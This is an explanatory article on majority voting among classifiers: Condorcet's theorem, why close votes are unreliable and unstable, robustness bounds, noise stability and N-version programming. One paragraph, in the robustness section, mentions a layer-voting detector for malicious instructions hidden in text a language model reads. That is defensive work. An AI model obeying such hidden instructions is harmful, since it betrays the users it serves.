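# Majority Voting Among Classifiers That Disagree, and Why Close Votes Are Fragile

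## How classifiers vote and what a close vote is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of answers. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a medical classifier might sort scans by whether they show a tumour. Most classifiers learn to sort from labelled examples, though a programmer can also write the rules by hand. An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called its members, and a rule for combining their outputs into one answer. The simplest rule is the majority vote, in which each member votes for one answer and the ensemble returns the answer with the most votes. Engineers build ensembles because a group of fairly good classifiers often makes fewer mistakes than any of its members alone. When the members split almost evenly, however, the result depends on very few votes.

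Members disagree because each one draws the line between two answers in a different place. Suppose one classifier flags every patient with a blood sugar reading above 125. That value is its decision boundary, the point at which its answer changes. If a second classifier has its boundary at 128, the two agree about nearly everyone and disagree only about patients with readings between 125 and 128. Real classifiers often weigh thousands of measurements at once, so the boundary is a complicated surface rather than a point, but members still disagree on exactly those inputs that fall on different sides of their boundaries.

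A classifier's boundary depends partly on its type. A decision tree, which works through a series of questions about the input, divides the inputs differently from a neural network. The boundary also depends on the training data. In bagging, a method available in the software library scikit-learn, each member learns from its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear twice and others not at all. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, adds more randomness by letting each tree consider only a random subset of the measurements at each question. Neural networks start training from random numbers, so two runs on identical data can end with different boundaries. When people write the programs by hand, different authors make different choices. A single language model that picks its words partly at random can also answer one question many times,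 and each answer can count as a vote.

### Counting the votes

With two answers and an odd number of members, one answer always gets more than half the votes. With three or more answers the winner may hold less than half, which is strictly speaking a plurality, though "majority vote" commonly covers both. The vote margin is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. A close vote is one whose margin is small compared with the number of members. Here are four ways nine members might vote among answers A, B and C, if ties go to the earlier letter:

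| Votes for A, B, C | Answer | Vote margin | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0 | A | 9 | none |
| 6, 3, 0 | A | 3 | none |
| 5, 4, 0 | A | 1 | the five that voted A |
| 4, 3, 2 | A | 1 | the four that voted A |

A pivotal member is one whose changed vote alone would change the ensemble's answer. In the 5–4 vote, each of the five majority members is pivotal, because B would win if any one of them switched to it. A flip is a change in a member's or the ensemble's answer when the input, the sampling or the training data changes slightly.

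An ensemble needs a rule for breaking ties. In scikit-learn, a tie goes to whichever label comes first in sort order, so one vote for class 1 and one for class 2 produces class 1. This is predictable, but renaming the classes could change the answer. Theorists usually break ties with a fair coin toss instead. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that, under this rule, an ensemble of ten independent and equally good members is exactly as reliable as one of nine. An ensemble can also abstain when the vote is too close, either by returning no answer or by referring the input to a person. A nine-member ensemble that requires a margin of at least three would abstain on every 5–4 vote.

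Counting votes ignores how confident each member was. Soft voting, the main alternative, averages the probabilities that members assign to each class. In scikit-learn's worked example, three members give class 1 probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and class 2 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, with the remainder on a third class. The averages are 0.37 and 0.40, so class 2 wins, as it would by two votes to one. If the second member instead gave 0.8 to class 1 and 0.1 to class 2, the averages would be 0.43 and 0.33, and class 1 would win because a confident minority can outweigh the majority under soft voting. Averaging can still produce close results, such as the 0.40 against 0.37 in the original example.

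"Margin" has another meaning in machine-learning theory. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) uses the standard definition, which is the total weight of the members that are right about an input minus the total weight of those that are wrong, with all the weights adding up to one. With equal weights, a 5–4 vote has a margin of +1/9 if the five are right and −1/9 if the four are. Computing this margin requires the true answer, whereas computing the vote margin requires only the votes. The theory shows that an ensemble with large positive margins on its training examples tends to do well on new inputs. This result concerns average accuracy and doesn't establish how far to trust a particular 5–4 vote.

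### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on majority voting, a theorem about group decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them right, and that every member has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half. It also assumes that the members are independent, meaning that one member's mistake carries no information about whether another is mistaken. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the ensemble grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties). The theorem is a large part of the case for ensembles, and *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists COVID-19 identification and colon cancer detection among the applications that draw on it.

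If an ensemble has nine independent members, each right 70% of the time, there are 126 ways to choose which five are right. Each has probability 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, so exactly five members are right on 17.2% of inputs. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine gives the majority vote an accuracy of 90.1%.

The majority's chance of being right varies widely from vote to vote around that average. Sasahara and colleagues give it as 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵈ), where q = 1 − p is a member's chance of being wrong and d is the vote margin. For the nine members, the formula gives the following values.

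| Split | Share of inputs | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 24.5% | 70.0% |
| 6–3 | 28.8% | 92.7% |
| 7–2 | 27.1% | 98.6% |
| 8–1 | 15.6% | 99.7% |
| 9–0 | 4.0% | 99.95% |

A 5–4 vote is right exactly as often as a single member, because four votes on each side cancel and one is left over. The number of members does not matter, so a 51–50 vote is no more reliable than a 5–4 vote. 5–4 votes occur on a quarter of the inputs and account for about three quarters of the ensemble's errors. If the ensemble abstained on all of them, it would be right on 96.6% of the inputs it still answered.

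Close votes also explain why the theorem holds. Adding two members to the nine can change the result only where the nine had split 5–4, because two votes can't overturn a wider margin. The new members correct a wrong majority when both are right, and overturn a correct one when both are wrong. Corrections are more common by a ratio of p to q, here seven to three, so accuracy rises from 90.1% to 92.2%.

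Disagreement alone is no cause for alarm. Twenty independent members, each right 90% of the time, will have at least two dissenters on about 61% of inputs. But Sasahara and colleagues calculate that their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. As such an ensemble grows, the dissenting share settles near q. A thousand members with p = 0.7 should split roughly 700 to 300. If they split 510 to 490 on some input, the most likely explanation is that p was not 0.7 on that input.

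### When most members are wrong

When each member's accuracy p is below one half, the theorem reverses, and adding members makes the majority less accurate. A majority of nine independent members with p = 0.4 is right only 26.7% of the time. By a bound in *Odds Law* (2026), a majority of 501 such members would be right on fewer than one in 20,000 inputs. Wider margins also become less likely to be right. With nine members at p = 0.4, a 5–4 vote is right 40% of the time and a 9–0 vote 2.5% of the time. The votes alone don't show whether p is above or below one half, because members with p = 0.3 produce the same splits, equally often, as members with p = 0.7.

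(One half is the dividing line only when there are two answers. With more, *Odds Law* shows that the right answer needs only to be likelier than each wrong one. Members that are right 40% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over three wrong answers, still converge on the truth.)

A classifier with a good record can still have p below one half on some inputs, because its record is an average over easy and hard ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which a seemingly honest witness lies. Judges who are usually right will usually be wrong about those trials. A photograph cropped and lit so that a dog resembles a wolf could mislead image classifiers in the same way. Adding classifiers to the ensemble does not help with such inputs. If the members are independent once the circumstances of a case are fixed, the accuracy of a very large ensemble approaches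 the share of cases where p is above one half, plus half the share where p is exactly one half. With 90% of cases easy, 4% neutral and 6% misleading, that limit is 92%.

Anyone who puts a classifier's average accuracy into the margin formula will tend to trust close votes too much. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of inputs for an ensemble of fourteen. In the first, p is 0.7 on every input. In the second, p is 0.89 on half the inputs and 0.51 on the rest, which also averages 0.7. The majority is right 93.8% of the time on the first set and 76.5% on the second. The gap is wider if we work out the same example for 8–6 votes alone. These are right 84.5% of the time on the first set but only 52% on the second, because nearly all the 8–6 votes there come from the hard half.

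### Correlated errors

Members have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Classifiers that never communicate can still have correlated errors, because they share causes of error, such as the same training examples or the same blurred image. *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) points out the extreme case, in which three identical classifiers are always wrong together, so voting does no better than one of them alone. For voting to help, members have to be accurate and make different mistakes.

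Real ensembles fall between fully independent errors and identical ones. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers in recordings of city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point above the best classifier. All three use the same underlying model and differ only in the examples or the stretch of recording it receives. The paper calls the correlation between their errors weak, which is hard to reconcile with a majority-vote error rate more than twice what independence predicts.

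Correlation can also make agreement less informative. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen members with p = 0.7 and strongly correlated errors were unanimously wrong on about one input in 66, compared with one in twenty million under independence. The correlated members also split less often than independent ones. Correlation does not always lower accuracy, since the same paper gives an example of a three-member ensemble with positively correlated errors whose majority is slightly more accurate than that of independent members (80% against 78.4%). Either way, the percentages in the margin table hold only for independent members.

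### What makes an input ambiguous

An ambiguous input is one on which competent judges differ, or one that lies near the line between two answers. Sometimes an input is ambiguous because information is missing, as when a scan is too blurred to show whether a shadow is a tumour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all the evidence before a jury can be inconclusive, so even an ideal reading of it may give the wrong verdict. Adding jurors would not supply the missing information, since they would see the same evidence.

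A value can also be close to a threshold. The patient with a reading of 126.5 was measured well, but the two classifiers with boundaries at 125 and 128 disagree, and a second blood sample might give 124 or 129.

People also sometimes disagree about what the answer ought to be. Two careful moderators can agree on every fact about a comment and still differ over whether it is abusive. They may disagree because the question has no settled standard of correctness until someone chooses one. Sasahara and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to questions with a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact. The question of whether a policy is fair usually has no such answer.

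Ambiguous inputs tend to produce close votes because they push each member's chance of choosing either answer towards one half. Misleading inputs can instead produce a wide margin for the wrong answer, so a rule that abstains on close votes will not catch those errors.

### Wrong, or easily reversed

A close vote is more often wrong than a wide one. It is also less stable, meaning that a small change to the input, the sampling or the training data can more easily reverse it. These two claims are easy to confuse, but Condorcet's theorem bears only on the first. It takes the votes on an input as given and gives the chance that the majority is right. It doesn't describe what would happen if the photograph were slightly darker or the training set had lost a few examples.

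The two claims also require different evidence. A researcher needs the true answers to check accuracy, but can check stability by making a small change, running the ensemble again and seeing whether its answer changes. This works even for the abusive comment, where nobody can agree on the true answer. An answer can have either property without the other. Nine members misled by the same photograph may return the same wrong answer however often someone adjusts the brightness, while a correct 5–4 vote may be reversed by retraining one member. A one-vote margin does not guarantee a reversal, though, because the input may lie far from a pivotal member's decision boundary, in which case a small change to the input will not change that member's vote.

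## Nine classifiers, one input: how many must change their answer

Suppose nine classifiers vote on an input with two possible answers, and A wins. Each classifier that switches from A to B takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin falls by two. With nine votes the margin m is always odd, and the ensemble's answer changes only if at least (m + 1)/2 of A's voters switch to B. One switch is enough at 5–4, while 7–2 requires three and 9–0 requires five. If some of B's voters switch to A at the same time, each of them cancels one switch to B, so more of A's voters must switch.

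### From flipped votes to a flipped answer

Now suppose that a slight change to the input makes each member flip with probability q = 0.1, independently of the others. At 5–4 the ensemble flips when more members leave A than join it. The probability that none of B's four supporters joins A is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A single departure from A's five is then enough, and this has probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.410. If exactly one member joins A (probability 0.292), at least two must leave (probability 0.081). The cases in which two or more join add only 0.0004. The ensemble therefore flips with probability

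0.656 × 0.410 + 0.292 × 0.081 + 0.0004 = 0.293.

At 7–2, the ensemble flips if departures from A exceed arrivals by at least three. With no arrivals (probability 0.81), at least three of the seven must leave, which has probability 0.0257. With one arrival (probability 0.18), at least four must leave, which has probability 0.0027. The ensemble therefore flips with probability 0.81 × 0.0257 + 0.18 × 0.0027, or about 2.1%. In a unanimous vote, no member can join A, so the ensemble flips only if at least five of the nine leave. Exactly five leave with probability 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, and including six or more brings the total to 0.09%. The table also shows the other splits and has a column for members that flip only 1% of the time.

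| Split | Members that must change | Ensemble flips at q = 0.1 | Ensemble flips at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 1 | 29.3% | 4.7% |
| 6–3 | 2 | 8.7% | 0.14% |
| 7–2 | 3 | 2.1% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 8–1 | 4 | 0.46% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 9–0 | 5 | 0.09% | 1 in 82 million |

A 5–4 vote is almost three times as likely to flip as any one of its members at q = 0.1, and almost five times as likely at q = 0.01. Without one of A's five supporters, the other eight members split four against four, so their changes are as likely to favour B as A. At q = 0.1, the eight are still tied after any changes with probability 0.518, which leaves the decision to the ninth member, who flips with probability 0.1. In the remaining 48.2% of cases, the eight decide the vote, and they favour B half the time. The total is 0.518 × 0.1 + 0.482 × 0.5, which is again 0.293. Because this total is a weighted average of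 q and one half, a one-vote majority is less stable than a single member for every q between 0 and one half.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, a 51–50 vote is as likely to be right as a 5–4 vote, because only the margin matters. But the 51–50 vote is less stable. It flips about 45% of the time at q = 0.1, because 101 members produce many more stray changes than nine do.

Voting can raise accuracy without making the answers more stable on average. When nine independent classifiers are each 70% accurate, their majority vote is 90% accurate. But if each classifier changes its answer with probability 0.1, whatever the input, the majority changes on 10.3% of inputs, slightly more often than a single classifier would. About 69% of those changes come from 5–4 votes, which occur on a quarter of inputs.

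### How far the input must move

The calculation so far gives every member the same chance of flipping. In practice, that chance depends on how far the member's decision boundary lies from the input. This distance is the size of the smallest input change that flips the member's vote.

A close vote can be more stable than a lopsided one. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar reading of 127, and each classifier flags readings above its own threshold. In one ensemble, five classifiers have thresholds from 117 to 121 and four have thresholds from 134 to 137. The vote is 5–4 to flag the patient, but the nearest of the five lower thresholds is six units away, so a second reading of 124 would give the same result. Another ensemble flags the patient by 7–2, with its seven lower thresholds spaced 0.1 apart from 126.3 to 126.9. A second reading of 126.7 would remove three of the seven votes and reverse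 the result.

A general bound connects the distances to the vote. List the distances of the winning members from smallest to largest, and write k for (m + 1)/2. Any input change smaller than the k-th distance on the list leaves the ensemble's answer as it was. The proof is short:

- Such a change can move at most k − 1 of the winning members, because the others are all at least the k-th distance away.
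- The losing members already vote for B, so if any of them move, they help A.
- With n members, A starts with (n + m)/2 votes and keeps at least (n + m)/2 − (k − 1) of them. This equals (n + 1)/2, which is a majority.

For a one-vote majority, k is 1, so the guarantee extends only as far as the smallest distance among the classifiers in the majority. That distance can still be large, as it is for the patient whose nearest threshold is 121. If one of the five thresholds were at 126.9, the guarantee would shrink to 0.1, however far away the other four were.

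Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, turn the same idea into a test. If more than half of the models are individually robust, meaning each keeps the right answer under every change up to a chosen size, then no such change can produce a majority for a wrong answer. The test gives only a lower bound on robustness, and in their experiments it was "almost useless" for majority votes among larger numbers of models. This was partly because of how they trained the models. In one ensemble of five that read handwritten digits, each model learned to be robust on just two of the ten digits. The test requires at least three robust models, but only one had trained for robustness on any given image.

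The bound can be lower than the true distance because it assumes the worst case, in which the same change flips every member that must change. Suppose the vote is 6–3, so two members must change, and the two supporters closest to flipping are each at distance 1. One flips if the first measurement rises by 1, and the other if the second does. Flipping both takes a rise of 1 in each measurement, a change of size √2, or about 1.41. If one flips when a measurement rises and the other when the same measurement falls, no change to that measurement alone will flip both. A change may also flip losing members to the winning side.

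*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to a detector of malicious instructions hidden in the text that a language model reads. Layers of the model vote on whether the text contains such an instruction, and each layer's distance is the gap between its score and its threshold. The paper states that the ensemble's distance is exactly the k-th smallest of these distances. It also notes that the effective distance is larger, because one change to the text has to change several layers' votes at once. This is correct, so the formula gives a guaranteed minimum but not, in general, the exact value.

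A bound that is easy to compute is useful because exact answers can take a great deal of computation. According to *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), checking whether an ensemble of decision trees keeps its answer under small changes is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper proposes training a restricted kind of ensemble that can be checked efficiently. The distance bound needs only one number per member, and it remains valid if that number is an underestimate.

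With weighted votes, the procedure is almost the same. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) sorts the members' safe distances from largest to smallest and adds up their weights until they pass half the total. The distance at that point is safe for the whole ensemble. With nine equal weights, this is the fifth-largest distance among the winning members, which at 7–2 is also the third-smallest. With three or more answers, supporters of a third answer can also move to the runner-up, so their distances matter too. At 4–3–2, one member moving from the third answer to the second produces a tie. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) handles this by assuming that every member without a guarantee votes for the runner-up.

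When the distances can't be computed, an engineer can estimate how stable the members' answers are by making small random changes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) scores each answer by the ensemble's margin minus a penalty for how much the members' outputs vary under such changes, so two answers with the same margin can receive different scores. Low-scoring cases go to a human expert. In the paper's experiments with language models, an ensemble let fewer wrong predictions go unchecked than a single model did, but referrals increased moderately.

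### Members that move together

The percentages for nine members assume that flips are independent. This is often a poor assumption because the members share an input, so darkening a photograph darkens it for all of them. Jonas and Evans note that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools another trained for the same task. Members' flips can be correlated whether or not their errors are, because a flip may turn a wrong vote into a right one.

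At the extreme, all nine members flip on the same 10% of occasions. A 5–4 vote for A then becomes a 5–4 vote for B, and a unanimous A becomes a unanimous B, so the ensemble flips 10% of the time whatever the margin. Compared with independent members, a 5–4 vote flips less often and a 9–0 vote flips more than a hundred times as often. If nine unanimous members instead move in three independent blocs of three, there are effectively three votes, and the ensemble flips only when at least two blocs do, which happens 2.8% of the time.

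Some patterns of change flip the ensemble more often than if all nine members changed together. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of a limit for five voting components, without assuming independence. The majority is wrong only if at least three members are wrong, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most a third of the sum of the members' error rates. The same reasoning applies to flips. At 9–0, at least five members must change to flip the ensemble, so the chance of a flip is at most a fifth of the sum of the nine flip rates, or 0.9/5 = 18%. The ensemble reaches that limit if exactly five members flip together on 18% of occasions, with a different five each time.

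| Split | Independent flips | All nine flip together | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 29.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 8.7% | 10% | 30% |
| 7–2 | 2.1% | 10% | 23% |
| 8–1 | 0.46% | 10% | 20% |
| 9–0 | 0.09% | 10% | 18% |

A wide margin still helps in the worst case, but much less than it does when members flip independently. If we know only that each member flips 10% of the time, a unanimous vote could still flip 18% of the time. The distance bound, however, holds regardless of which members change together.

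### Many members voting like coin tosses

On a very ambiguous input, members may vote almost as if they were tossing coins. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) uses "influence" for the probability that a given member is pivotal when the votes are independent and equally likely to go either way. Under majority voting, each of nine members is pivotal when the other eight split 4–4. Of the 256 ways the eight can vote, 70 are ties, so the influence is 27.3%. For a large number of members n, *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (Cerf, 2024) gives the approximation √(2/(πn)), which is 26.6% for nine members, 7.9% for 101 and 0.8% for 10,001.

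Each member matters less as the ensemble grows, yet the ensemble doesn't become more stable. One member flips 10% of the time at q = 0.1, three voting by majority flip 13.6% of the time, and nine flip 17.6% of the time. The rate keeps rising towards a limit of

arccos(1 − 2q)/π,

which is 20.5% at q = 0.1. This formula comes from comparing the margin before the change with the margin after it. With many members, the two behave like a pair of bell-curve variables with correlation 1 − 2q. Picture them as the coordinates of one random point in the plane, measured along two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(1 − 2q). The margins have opposite signs when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. Together the wedges cover a share arccos(1 − 2q)/π of the full circle.

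*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) illustrates this kind of noise with voting machines that record 1% of votes wrongly. In a large election with evenly divided voters, the formula gives a 6.4% chance that such errors change the winner. For a small error rate q, the chance is roughly (2/π)√q, so cutting the error rate by a factor of 100 cuts the chance of a changed result by a factor of only 10.

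These rates apply only when the members are evenly split. If a tenth of each side flips, a 700–300 split becomes about 660–340, so a reversal is practically impossible. Adding members therefore makes the ensemble much more stable on inputs where a clear majority agrees, but slightly less stable where the members are evenly split.

### Could another voting rule do better?

A rule that always returned A would never flip, but it would be useless, so theorists consider only balanced rules, which choose each answer half the time when the votes are coin tosses. Mossel proves that the most stable balanced rule is to copy a single member, which flips with probability q. Voting theorists call this a dictatorship. Letting only three of the nine members vote is also more stable than letting all nine vote, with a flip rate of 13.6% instead of 17.6%. But rules like these give up accuracy that voting was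 meant to provide.

Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved what happens when no member dominates. Their theorem has the name Majority Is Stablest. Fix a flip rate q above zero and no greater than one half, and choose any tolerance ε above zero. There is then a threshold such that every balanced rule in which each member's influence is below it flips with probability at least

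arccos(1 − 2q)/π − ε.

*Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) states the theorem in this form, while the original paper gives the equivalent upper limit on stability. Since majority voting's chance of changing its answer approaches arccos(1 − 2q)/π, no balanced rule without a dominant member is appreciably more stable in the limit. The proof shows that rules of this kind behave almost the same when bell-curve variables replace the individual votes. It then uses an older theorem by Borell, which shows that the most stable way to divide such variables into two answers is a straight cut, like the one majority voting makes.

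Other rules in which each member has a small influence can flip much more often. In a two-stage vote like an electoral college, members form equal groups, each group takes a majority vote, and a majority of the groups decides. Mossel's formula for many large groups gives a flip rate of about 30% at q = 0.1, compared with 20.5% for a direct vote. Garban and Steif describe a rule that combines votes in threes, then combines the results in threes, and so on. With 81 members it flips 27% of the time, and as the number of stages grows the rate approaches 50%, the rate expected if the new answer were unrelated to the old one.

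The theorem has two limitations for real ensembles. First, it describes very large ensembles, and the error term in the 2008 paper shrinks extremely slowly. With a million members, each has an influence of about 0.0008 under majority voting, and the main part of the error term is around 0.28, larger than the flip rate being estimated. Second, the theorem keeps q fixed as the ensemble grows. If flips are so rare that two almost never happen together, the ensemble's flip rate is q times the average number of pivotal members. Cerf reports that majority voting gives the highest average of any rule in which an extra vote for an answer never hurts it. For 101 members the average is about eight, so an ensemble whose members flip once in a million trials flips about eight times in a million.

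### Averaging instead of counting

Soft voting makes the ensemble's score change smoothly, but a small change can still flip its answer. When a member's probability for A falls from 0.51 to 0.49, its whole vote switches under counting, while under averaging the ensemble's score falls by only 0.02/9, or about 0.002. The errors of different members also partly cancel in the average, an effect that *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses for image classifiers that work on noisy copies of a picture. With two possible answers, however, the ensemble still switches between them at 0.5, so a fall in the score from 0.501 to 0.499 changes the answer.

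Either counting or soft voting can be more stable on a particular input. Suppose four members give A a probability of 0.9, one gives it 0.51, and the other four give it 0.4. A wins 5–4 under counting and has an average of 0.63 under soft voting. If a small input change lowers every probability by 0.02, the member at 0.51 switches to B and counting returns B, while the average is still 0.61. Now suppose five members give A 0.55 and four give it 0.46. A again wins under both methods, with an average of 0.51. The same change of 0.02 leaves the count at 5–4 for A but lowers the average to 0.49, so only soft voting flips. Averaging protects an answer when its supporters are confident, but offers little protection when the average is close to 0.5.

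Averaging has the same problem when the models change instead of the input. Banerjee and colleagues note that two small ensembles trained by the same procedure can give different answers to the same input if their averages lie near the decision boundary. Larger ensembles vary less but take more compute to run.

An ensemble can avoid the hard cut by returning more than one answer. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a rule called the inflated argmax, which returns every answer that would win clearly if the averaged probabilities changed by a small, fixed amount. It would return both A and B at 0.51 against 0.49, and again at 0.49 against 0.51. The paper studies changes to the training data and reports that the method needs an ensemble whose members learned from random subsets of those data. The returned set still changes at some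 point, because a high enough score for A gives A alone, but a small change can then only add or remove B, not replace A with B. The user has to accept an undecided result on close inputs, similar to what happens when an ensemble abstains.

### From one input to a whole dataset

An engineer choosing an ensemble also needs to know how often close votes are right across a dataset. *When are ensembles really effective?*, by Theisen, Kim and colleagues, defines a condition called competence. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an input. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2, W falls in [t, 1/2) at least as often as in [1/2, 1 − t]. With nine members, this means that right 5–4 votes must be at least as common as wrong ones. The same must hold for 5–4 and 6–3 votes counted together, and so on until unanimous votes are included.

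Competence guarantees that the majority is wrong no more often than the average member, because every wrong majority can be paired with a right one that is at least as close. For example, if six of the nine members are wrong on one input, at least three are wrong on its partner, for a total of at least nine wrong votes out of eighteen. On that pair, the average member is wrong at least half the time, and the majority is wrong exactly half the time. The majority is right on any unpaired inputs, so these can only add to the members' errors.

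An ensemble that isn't competent can do worse than its average member. Suppose all nine members are right on 64% of inputs, and on the other 36% five are wrong and four are right. The average member is wrong on 20% of inputs, but the majority is wrong on 36%. With larger ensembles, the majority's error rate can approach twice the average member's. Theisen and colleagues regard such cases as pathological. They found competence in the ensembles they tested, which included random forests and neural networks working on images, film reviews and chemical data.

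Competence ensures that voting does no harm, but it doesn't determine how much voting helps. The same paper measures the benefit as the proportion of the average member's error that voting removes. It bounds this benefit using the disagreement-error ratio, which is the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the average member's error rate. For a competent ensemble choosing between two answers, the benefit is at most the ratio and at least the ratio minus one. Suppose the average error is 20%. If members disagree on 10% of inputs, the ratio is 0.5, so voting removes at most half of the error and the majority is wrong at least 10% of the time. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, the ratio is 1.5, so voting removes at least half of the error and the majority is wrong at most 10% of the time.

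In six of the eight settings that Theisen and colleagues plotted, the benefit of voting rose almost linearly with the ratio, with correlations of at least 0.96. The other two, both on thyroid data, had correlations near 0.8. Neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly tended to have low ratios and gain little from voting. For 25 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned from different starting points, the ratio was below one on every task. Random forests gained much more, even when each tree fitted its training examples perfectly.

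An ensemble with a high ratio tends to be less stable. In a 5–4 vote, 20 of the 36 pairs of members disagree, compared with 14 at 7–2 and none at 9–0. For a given average error, an ensemble with more disagreement therefore tends to have more close votes, even though its majority is more often right. How easily those votes flip depends on the members' distances, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Two ensembles can also have the same average error and the same disagreement but different majority errors, because their close votes may fall on different sides. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, capture this with a quantity they call polarization. It is the share of inputs on which more than half the members are wrong, divided by the average of W². It ranges from 0 to 4, and competent ensembles never exceed 2. In the authors' examples a fixed share of the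 members always gives one answer and the rest always give the other:

| Members for each answer | Majority always right | Majority right half the time | Majority always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0 | 1.6 | 1.78 |
| 51% and 49% | 0 | 2.0 | 3.84 |

The values in the last column follow the paper's definition. The paper prints 3.2 and about 4 there because it reuses the average of W² from the half-right case. When the majority is wrong, polarization is higher for the closer split because fewer wrong votes were enough to produce the error.

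When there are only two possible answers, the majority's error rate can be calculated exactly from the average error, the disagreement and the polarization. If a fraction W of the members are wrong on an input, two randomly drawn members disagree on it with probability 2W(1 − W). Subtracting half the disagreement from the average error therefore gives the average of W², and multiplying this by the polarization gives the majority's error rate. With an average error of 20%, disagreement of 30% and polarization of 4/3, the majority is wrong on 6.7% of inputs.

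Kim and colleagues chose 4/3 because they conjecture that polarization stays below that value for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. In their tests on image datasets, this held for all but one such ensemble. They also found that polarization was nearly constant for a given dataset, whatever the network's design. This lets them train three classifiers, measure how often those classifiers err and disagree, and estimate the error rate of a much larger ensemble before building it.

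## Independently written programs that vote on one decision

N-version programming applies majority voting to ordinary software. Several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. Each program, called a version, runs on every input, and a voter returns the output that most versions produced. Computer scientists proposed the method in the late 1970s for systems where a programming mistake could be dangerous. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway signalling, nuclear reactor protection and Airbus flight controls among the method's applications.

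If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped devise the method, called it a "fundamental conjecture" that separate teams would rarely produce similar errors at the same point.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published a test of independence in 1986. Twenty-seven students at the two universities each wrote a Pascal program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results into a yes or a no. It also outputs its intermediate results, for a total of 241 true-or-false values per input.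 A program counted as failing if any of these values differed from a reference program's, even if its launch decision was right.

Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

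At these rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255. Under independence the standard deviation is about 11, so the actual number was about 100 standard deviations too high. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Shared teachers can't explain the correlated failures, because they all involved versions from both universities.

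Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for majorities of three. More exactly, the published counts show that the average trio failed on 37 inputs in a million, one-nineteenth of the average version's rate. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one in a million. A majority vote of all 27 versions would have made no mistakes, because on every input at least 19 of them were right.

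Hard inputs alone can produce correlated errors. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.01%, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Bishop notes that, in a refinement of this theory, failures can also coincide less often than chance if different teams find different inputs hard. In a reactor-protection experiment, some pairs of faults never coincided, because one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so at least one of the two was always right on a yes-or-no question.

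### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that they had no development standard to follow, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. As evidence of the programs' quality, they noted that single versions failed on 0.07% of inputs in their experiment, compared with 27% in one of Kelly's, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.

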